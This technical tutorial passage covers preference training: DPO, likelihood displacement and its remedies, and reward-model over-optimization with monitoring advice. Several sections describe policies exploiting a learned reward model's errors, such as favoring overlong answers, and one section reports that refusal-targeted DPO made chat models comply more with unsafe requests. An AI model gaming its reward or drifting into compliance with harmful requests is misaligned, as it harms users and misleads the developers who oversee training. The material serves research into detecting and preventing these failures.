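PRISM had mixed effects on policy training. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PRISM as the reward solved 42.5% of grade-school math problems, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original classifier. It did slightly worse on two harder benchmarks, scoring 5.9% instead of 6.3% on one and 4.0% instead of 5.0% on the other.

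### Choosing a method

In the table, "labels" means what the developer has or can afford to collect.

| Use | Labels | Method | What sets the zero | Cost and main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry scorer | Nothing, and the task doesn't need it | Cheapest to train, but the scores mean little on their own |
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Many numerical ratings per prompt | Regression on differences | Nothing, and the task doesn't need it | Little extra computation, but unreliable if responses rarely differ in what matters |
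| Combining several scorers | Comparisons | Centering penalty or a shared reference response | A convention | Almost free, but says nothing about quality |
| Filtering across prompts | Ratings of single responses | Regression on ratings | The rating guidelines | Needs several raters per response, who may differ in strictness |
| Accepting, rejecting or stopping | Choices that include "reject all" | Outside option with a calibrated cutoff | The annotators' standard for each prompt | One extra option for annotators, but a strict cutoff withholds many good responses |
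| Accepting or rejecting | Comparisons only | Language-model judge with written criteria | The criteria and the model's prior knowledge | Slower scoring, and needs a check against human ratings |
| Checking reasoning steps | Steps marked correct or incorrect | Classifier, then training on pairs | The marks, through a cutoff set after training | A second training stage, and more correct steps rejected |

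## Training the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses

A developer who has comparisons and only wants a better policy does not need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses with a classification loss, so it also needs no value function and no sampling during training. The mismatch then arises within the policy itself, because the training loss always compares two responses, while in use the policy receives only a prompt and its absolute probabilities determine what it writes.

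### The policy's probabilities as scores

DPO starts from the earlier formula for π*, the best policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β · ln[π*(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] + β · ln Z(x).

The last term is a prompt offset, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. With the policy in training, π, in place of π*, the loss for one pair is

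loss = −log σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)), where r̂(y) = β · ln[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)].

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the starting model to produce the response, and negative if the policy is less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model takes this form once a suitable offset that depends only on the prompt is added. The offset is fixed because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. A policy therefore cannot make every response more likely, but it can make both compared responses less likely. If their log-probabilities fall by the same amount, other responses become more likely and the loss does not change.

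Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) · [∇ln π(y⁺) − ∇ln π(y⁻)].

The first part is a weight, which is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes act on the same parameters, so lowering the rejected response's probability can also lower the preferred response's probability, by more than the bracket's other term raises it.

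### A growing gap between two shrinking probabilities

Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −11. The table shows three possible results of training.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Preferred response compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −11 | 1 | |
| Both fall | −12 | −16 | 4 | 7.4 times less likely |
| Only the rejected response falls | −10 | −14 | 4 | Equally likely |
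| The preferred response rises | −8 | −12 | 4 | 7.4 times more likely |

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554 in all three cases, so a developer who watches only the loss or the gap cannot tell which case occurred.

When the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, they lose only about 0.006 percentage points of probability together. A user would never notice this loss by itself, because there are so many ways to write a long answer that any particular one is very unlikely. The loss matters more as a sign that similar answers may also have become less likely. If the total probability of all good answers to a prompt fell from 74% to 10%, other answers would gain those 64 points, and the comparisons may carry no information about those other answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability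 of good responses that are missing from the data.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the loss but also the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

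The researchers first studied this in a simple setting, where a language model reads a statement and says in one word whether it agrees. They trained the model to imitate the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
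|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

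This happens because a language model scores each word by how well the word's vector matches the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors have a single component, which is +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never, and the internal state is a single number. Training can favor No over Never only by raising that number, which also favors Yes over No. If the three words start at 5%, 85% and 10%, raising the number by 2 increases the log-probability gap between No and Never by 2, as intended, but it also raises Yes from 5% to 76% and lowers No from 85% to 24%. Real vectors have thousands of components, but the same thing can happen whenever the preferred and rejected words share most of what distinguishes them from the alternatives.

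Longer responses add another cause, which researchers call the squeezing effect. *MaPPO* (2025) describes it as DPO lowering the probability of all responses except the most likely one. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. One large gradient step on the words' scores changes the probabilities to about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected word loses less than one point, but the top word gains eight, mostly from the other two. If the preferred word follows the same text, the upward push on it cancels this side effect. Once the two responses diverge, their next words follow different texts, so the cancellation no longer works.

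Squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found for models that read images and text. Sampling the pairs from the policy makes such cases rarer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason DPO often works better on the policy's own responses. It also proposes training the policy before DPO to make the rejected responses more likely. But a policy's own responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other, and this similarity also causes displacement.

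### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues demonstrated the danger with two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt in a public benchmark, they sampled two responses from each model. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

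On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another. As in the example of No and Never, some of the probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, which here was compliance.

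To find the harmful pairs in advance, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. If H⁺ is the sum of the state vectors over the preferred response and H⁻ the same sum over the rejected one, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

Their theory predicts that the preferred response's probability drops more when this similarity score is higher. They tested this on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of characters or words that differ between the two responses, an earlier candidate for predicting displacement, did not predict the drop.

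In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses also prevented the fall, though filtering raised refusal rates more. Discarding 85% to 95% of the data wastes a lot of work if people labeled it. This matters less when a developer can easily sample new pairs and keep those in which one response refuses and the other complies.

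### What later work adds

Researchers have continued to see the pattern in newer models. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar curve in a model that handles images and text, where the implicit reward fell to about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones. A reward of +2 means the preferred responses were still more likely than at the start of training, so a decline from a peak is not always displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

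Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* why the loss permits the fall. DPO's derivation assumes a KL penalty that covers every possible response. They prove that the same loss also follows from a problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. A response whose probability is t times its starting value contributes an amount proportional to t · ln t to this penalty, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Solutions to this second problem therefore cut the probability of every compared response to about 37% of its starting value or less, provided some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. The proof shows that DPO's loss does not rule out such solutions, but not that training will reach them.

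SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses a penalty proportional to (ln t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Reddit summaries, it caused less displacement than DPO and performed competitively. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the DPO loss and uses an optimizer that avoids sharp curvature. It attributes squeezing to the downward push on rejected responses, which grows fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

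### Four remedies and what they constrain

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the gap when the preferred response becomes less likely than at the start:

loss = −log σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) − λ · max(0, −r̂(y⁺))).

The penalty sets a price on the fall, but no hard limit. With λ = 5, a preferred response at −12 gives the same loss as in the DPO example if the rejected response falls to −26 instead of −16. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Rethinking DPO*, that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without making the preferred one likely. (The abbreviation DPOP usually means DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a method that penalizes the starting model's most predictable response.)

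Cho and colleagues propose limiting how much the policy can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. They replace that response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. With equal weights and a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least half of its starting probability as long as the loss keeps falling. They also examine the common practice of adding an imitation term, −α · ln π(y⁺). With β = 0.1 and α = 1, this term pushes the preferred response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the policy may mostly learn to copy the data. In their calculations, α = 0.1 was too weak to correct DPO, and α = 10 moved the policy far from the starting model.

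Noise contrastive alignment judges each response separately. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive it from the task of guessing whether a response came from the ideal policy or the starting model. For a pair, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(y⁺)) − ½ · log σ(−r̂(y⁺)) − ½ · log σ(−r̂(y⁻)).

The first two terms pull in opposite directions and balance at r̂(y⁺) = ln 2, so the preferred response has a target above its starting probability, while the rejected one has no lower limit. The researchers trained two Mistral models on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. The larger model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with their method. The smaller model's average rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with their method, but much of the lead over DPO came from two sets of simple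 math word problems.

Cal-DPO gives both responses a target. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared terms to a DPO loss without β:

(ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − 1/(2β))² + (ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] + 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 above the starting log-probability for the preferred response and 5 below for the rejected one. These numbers are a convention, like the zero point of a centering penalty. The target for the preferred response can also be impossible to reach, since raising a log-probability by 5 makes the response 148 times more likely, and a word that starts at 85% cannot rise that much. On grade-school math, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% before training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO.

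SimPO addresses a related mismatch. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) observe in *SimPO* that DPO's reward measures change from the starting model, which plays no part when the policy writes. If a preferred response rises from −16 to −15 and a rejected one falls from −10 to −12, DPO ranks them correctly, but the rejected one is still 20 times as likely. After DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses this average as the reward:

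loss = −log σ(β · ln π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − β · ln π(y⁻)/|y⁻| − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Dropping the starting model saves memory, about 70 to 140 GB for a policy with 70 billion parameters according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also warns that the policy is freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent this.

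On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO raised a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate to 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. DPO's tendency to make the rejected response more likely than the preferred one in half of the pairs is not necessarily a fault. Even the ideal policy under a KL penalty may do this if the starting model seldom wrote the preferred response.

The table shows each loss applied to the example in which both responses fall, with β = 0.1 except for SimPO. The SimPO calculation uses β = 2, γ = 1 and ten tokens per response.

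| Method | Target for the preferred response | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | None, but a penalty below −10 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Noise contrastive alignment | −3.1 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Cal-DPO | −5 | 50.69 | 49.05 |
| SimPO | None | 1.17 | 0.80 |

Only DPO-Positive's loss rises. With noise contrastive alignment and Cal-DPO, the drop in the rejected response's likelihood just outweighs the drop in the preferred one's, but neither loss can reach its minimum unless the preferred response becomes much more likely than it was at the start. SimPO doesn't limit how far the preferred response's likelihood can fall, so it is a poor choice for preventing displacement.

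### When a fall does no harm

Some decline in the log-probability of preferred responses is a mathematical consequence of training. *From r to Q* (2024) considers the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses from the starting model, π₀. This average equals minus the KL divergence of the starting model from the policy, π, so it is negative whenever the two differ. For example, if the starting model writes two responses equally often and the policy writes them 73% and 27% of the time, the average is −0.12. Developers often train the starting model to imitate the preferred responses before they run DPO. Those responses then resemble the starting model's own samples, so their log-probability should fall on average even if DPO works as intended.

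A higher probability for the preferred responses doesn't guarantee better output either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, each with six settings. A reward model judged their answers to 433 prompts against those of other chatbots. The win probability did not rise steadily with the likelihood of the preferred responses, and a curve fitted the data about 25% more closely than a straight line. Policies that gave these responses a higher likelihood tended to have better factual recall, while those with a slightly lower likelihood tended to give more varied answers and do better on new prompts.

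Xiao and colleagues report results that support the same conclusion. They used GPT-4 to compare a small model's responses with those of its starting model and with the preferred responses in the data, then averaged the two win rates.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO with an imitation term | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9% | 63.3% |
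| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Two methods designed to keep the preferred response's probability from falling did no better than DPO in three of four comparisons. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of rejected responses helps DPO generalize better than imitation learning does.

Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability matters depends largely on how many good answers the prompt has. In math and coding, the preferred response is often a correct solution, and few alternatives are as good. Chen and colleagues recommend their method for such tasks and suggest that DPO may be better for summaries and role-play, which have many good answers. Refusals don't fit this division well. There are many ways to refuse a request, but in Razin and colleagues' experiment the probability went to answers that complied.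 For safety training, a developer should therefore use pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, even if the policy's answers to ordinary requests have improved.

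## Detecting when the policy has moved beyond the compared responses

The response pairs used to train a reward model usually come from earlier models. As training changes the policy, it can begin to produce responses unlike any in those pairs. The reward model still scores these responses, but the scores are extrapolations, and so are the differences between them.

Suppose every response in the comparison data has between 50 and 300 words, and annotators tend to choose the longer one because it is more complete. The scorer learns to add 1 point per 100 words. Later the policy writes answers of 800 and 1,000 words, which score 8 and 10, although readers prefer the shorter one. Subtracting the prompt's mean score gives advantages of −1 and +1, so GRPO would reinforce the worse answer. Unlike a prompt offset, this error differs between the two scores, so subtracting the same number from both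 cannot correct it.

### What the pairs cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out which score differences a data set supports. Their scorer is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ, where φ lists a response's features and θ their weights. The pairs enter through a matrix

S = the average over all pairs of (φ⁺ − φ⁻)(φ⁺ − φ⁻)ᵀ,

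which records how much the two responses in a pair differed in each feature or combination of features. If θ* are the true weights, the best-fitting weights θ̂ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ C · √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where d is the number of features, n the number of pairs and C a constant. The left side is the typical error in the score gap over the compared pairs, so four times as many pairs halve the bound on that error. But if no pair differs in some feature, the weight on it can be completely wrong without affecting the left side at all.

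The scorer can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which always choosing the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

For a simpler example, suppose annotators compare response A with C a thousand times and with B only once. B is worse than A and would win 30% of comparisons between them. If B wins its one comparison, its best-fitting score is far above A's, and the policy produces B, whose true reward is 0.85 points lower than A's. This happens 30% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.25 points, and another million comparisons of A with C would not reduce it.

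Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the lowest average score that is consistent with the data. If the policy's responses have average features φ̄, that score is

(φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − f · √[(φ̄ − v)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄ − v)].

The first term is the estimated score relative to a reference v. The second is a penalty that grows when the policy differs from the reference in ways that few pairs cover. f is the size of the error bound, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. In the example, B's score is based on a single comparison, so it gets a large penalty and the policy writes A. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

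Uncertainty is measured relative to a reference response because comparisons don't determine the scores' offset. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight, and the uncertainty about the first response's score alone grows without limit as λ approaches zero. If the second response is the reference, subtracting its features from the first's leaves (0, 1), and the uncertainty is at most 1.

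A reference does not make up for missing coverage, though. If we add a third feature that neither response has, such as citing sources, a new response that cites sources has features (1, 1, 1), or (0, 1, 1) relative to the reference. The third feature remains after the subtraction, so the uncertainty is again unlimited.

Developers cannot compute this penalty directly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see a practical substitute in regularization that keeps the policy near its starting point. A KL penalty is an imperfect substitute because it measures distance from the starting model, not from the compared responses. If the pairs came from other models, they may not cover the policy's responses even before its training begins.

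Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO and DPO can reach the best policy from a fixed data set only if its comparisons cover all prompts and responses uniformly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so any data set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The practical requirement is much weaker because responses share features, but a reward model can learn from comparisons only about features that differ within some pairs. Xiong and colleagues recommend pessimism when the data set is fixed, and collecting new comparisons during training when it is not.

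### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model that is accurate on typical responses can still make a few large errors, and maximizing its score selects for those errors. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this as a mismatch between the reward model's error and the policy's regret, meaning how much worse the policy does than the best one. They prove that a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But they show that for any fixed error level, some data distributions allow high regret. They also show that similar problems persist with the kind of regularization used in RLHF.

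Suppose a scorer is right except on 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's responses, which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error is 0.001 points, and a test on 1,000 responses would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Moving all of the policy's probability onto the overrated responses requires a KL divergence of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 from the starting model. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 points while the score rises by about 10, so the penalty does not prevent this shift.

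Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask what pairwise accuracy guarantees for best-of-n. They define the pairwise error ε as the average disagreement between the scorer and the true reward about which of two responses from the starting model is better. Scores that are all exactly ten times the true reward are far off, but they give an ε of zero and do no harm in best-of-n.

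More seriously, a small ε does not limit how much true reward best-of-n can lose. The pairwise error counts wrong orderings but does not measure how bad the wrongly chosen response is. In the example above, best-of-n with n = 10,000 would return an overrated response 63% of the time, and the pairwise error would be tiny whether those responses were slightly disappointing or dangerous.

Sriraman and Block obtain a guarantee for win rates. Best-of-n returns any response at most n times as often as the starting model does, so disagreement between the scorer and the true reward can grow at most n-fold. If the scorer and the true reward disagree on 1% of the starting model's pairs, they may disagree on up to 16% of comparisons between a best-of-16 response and one from the starting model. A larger n also makes it easier to find good responses, so some intermediate n gives the best guarantee. With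 that n, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

They also propose a variant in which the developer draws n responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. With n = 64 and M = 16, the developer picks randomly from the best four. With this variant, drawing more samples no longer increases the risk from scoring errors, although the developer still has to choose M. They prove these results for win rate, which they consider the more natural goal when all labels are comparisons. But a harmful answer and a dull one count as equal losses in a win rate, so a developer who relies on it must also count unacceptable answers separately.

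### Measuring over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen annotators' ratings fall while the learned score rose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, instead of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized against each scorer with best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

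The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the scorer and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at ln d = a/b − 1 for PPO. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

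Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a KL limit that suits one method does not suit the other. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

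Gao and colleagues also explain why random noise cannot be the whole cause. If the learned score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of learned score brings on average

Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(noise)]

points of true value. That fraction is always positive, so noise alone slows the improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the decline mainly to responses that lie outside the scorer's training data, and give length as an example. One limitation is that the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out cases in which annotators themselves choose the wrong response.

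DPO and similar methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses with those in the data set. The formula for PPO fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

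How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

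s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only like √(2 ln m). Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. If p = 1%, then 100,000 comparisons put this point at K = 7.6. A million comparisons raise it to 9.9 and the maximum gain by only 14%.

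In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the scorers' best gains, although a plain logarithm of M often fitted almost as well. The formula's value of K is not reliable enough to copy into a PPO run, because p is unknown for real data sets, the theory leaves out what a scorer learns about responses that nobody compared, and the experiments covered best-of-n and reweighted samples but no policy training.

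### Collecting new comparisons

If the policy has left the compared responses behind, the obvious response is to compare its current ones. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit by splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new scorer for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [a − b · ln(d/k)] = d · (a − b · ln d) + b · d · ln k.

The extra term grows quickly at first and then slows. The second round adds 0.69 · b · d, the third 0.41 · b · d and the fourth 0.29 · b · d.

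Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

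After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the original model each time, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Training the scorer on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the latest 1,000 comparisons worked less well, but still clearly better than stopping after one round. Since that scorer saw no more comparisons than the first one did, its advantage must come from which responses were compared. The scorer trained on all rounds may also have done better because it had more data.

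Averaging the outputs or weights of the scorers from all rounds brought no clear gain over using the latest scorer alone. With larger scorers, some ways of combining them came close to the results from combined data.

Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was most reliable. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies improved the policy steadily, but it did not fix runs that had already over-optimized badly.

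Improvement leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. The leveling off resembles what Gao and colleagues predicted, but their formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, and in the best runs they did not because those runs restarted each round. All of these models were small, and the results need to be confirmed with larger policies and human annotators.

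### Is training on comparisons to blame?

The prompt offset is not the general cause of over-optimization, because in the experiments the gold score also falls under best-of-n sampling, which an offset does not affect.

The studies by Gao et al., Wolf et al. and Aouad et al. cannot show whether comparisons make over-optimization worse than ratings would, because they trained all their scorers on pairs and none on absolute labels. A scorer trained on ratings would also have to extrapolate to 1,000-word answers if its training data stopped at 300 words. Research on learning from fixed data sets with ordinary numerical rewards makes similar assumptions about coverage.

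Comparisons also don't show whether a feature helps if the two responses to a prompt never differ in it. If both responses cite sources on some prompts and neither does on others, only ratings may show whether citing sources helps. If the policy then starts citing sources on new prompts, the comparison data gives its scorer no basis for scoring that change, while rating data may.

Researchers could measure how much the train-test mismatch matters by having one gold model label the same responses in two ways, by choosing between them and by scoring each one. They would train one scorer on each kind of label, match the two for accuracy within prompts, optimize a policy against each, and compare the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks.

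### Monitoring a training run

To detect over-optimization, the developer needs a judgment of the policy's current responses that is independent of the reward model. The reward model's own score rises during training whether or not the responses improve. Its accuracy on the original held-out pairs stays the same, because neither the reward model nor those pairs change while the policy trains.

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts and stores one response to each from the starting model as a fixed reference. At regular checkpoints, the policy answers these prompts, and the developer records four things:

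- the average score of the new responses minus the scores of their references
- the KL divergence, estimated as the average of ln[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] over the policy's own responses
- the win rate against the references according to a separate judge, which sees each pair in both orders
- the scorer's accuracy on newly labeled pairs of the current policy's responses

The judge should not share the scorer's training data, because a judge with the same bias toward long answers would also rate them highly. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

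The table shows an invented run with 500 prompts and 200 newly labeled pairs per checkpoint. The predicted win rate is the average of σ(new score − reference score), the scorer's estimate of how often the judge will prefer the new response to the reference.

| Training steps | KL divergence | Score minus reference | Predicted win rate | Judge's win rate | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
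| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.8 | 67% | 58% | 69% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.5 | 78% | 65% | 67% |
| 600 | 9 | 2.1 | 85% | 68% | 62% |
| 800 | 16 | 2.7 | 90% | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 3.2 | 93% | 54% | 51% |

The score rises throughout, but the judge's win rate peaks at step 600 and then falls. A prompt offset cannot explain this, because the third column already subtracts each reference's score. The likely cause, shown in the last column, is that the scorer gradually loses the ability to rank the policy's own responses.

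The developer should set the stopping rule before the run, so that no one is tempted to continue because the score is rising. One reasonable rule is to stop when the judge's win rate falls more than two standard errors below its best value. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference in win rate between two checkpoints is about 3 points, if the two measurements are treated as independent. The drop from 68% to 63% is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, and this rule would not stop the run until step 1,000.

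A second rule is to pause when accuracy on new pairs is no longer clearly above 50%. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the 55% accuracy at step 800 would pause the run. Low accuracy can also mean that the policy's responses have become nearly identical. To check this, the developer can have two annotators label the same pairs. If the annotators agree with each other far more often than the scorer agrees with them, the scorer is causing the low accuracy.

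After stopping, the developer returns to the checkpoint from step 600 and measures its win rate again on new prompts, because the best of six noisy results tends to be too high. The KL divergence of 9 at that checkpoint is a sensible first limit for the next run with the same algorithm and a similar data set.

If the policy still isn't good enough, the next step is to label more of its current responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pairs whose features differ in the ways the existing data cover least. For the 1,000-word answers, that would mean pairing long responses with short ones. The results of Wolf and colleagues support adding these labels to the old ones, training a new scorer on all of them, and restarting the policy from the original model.
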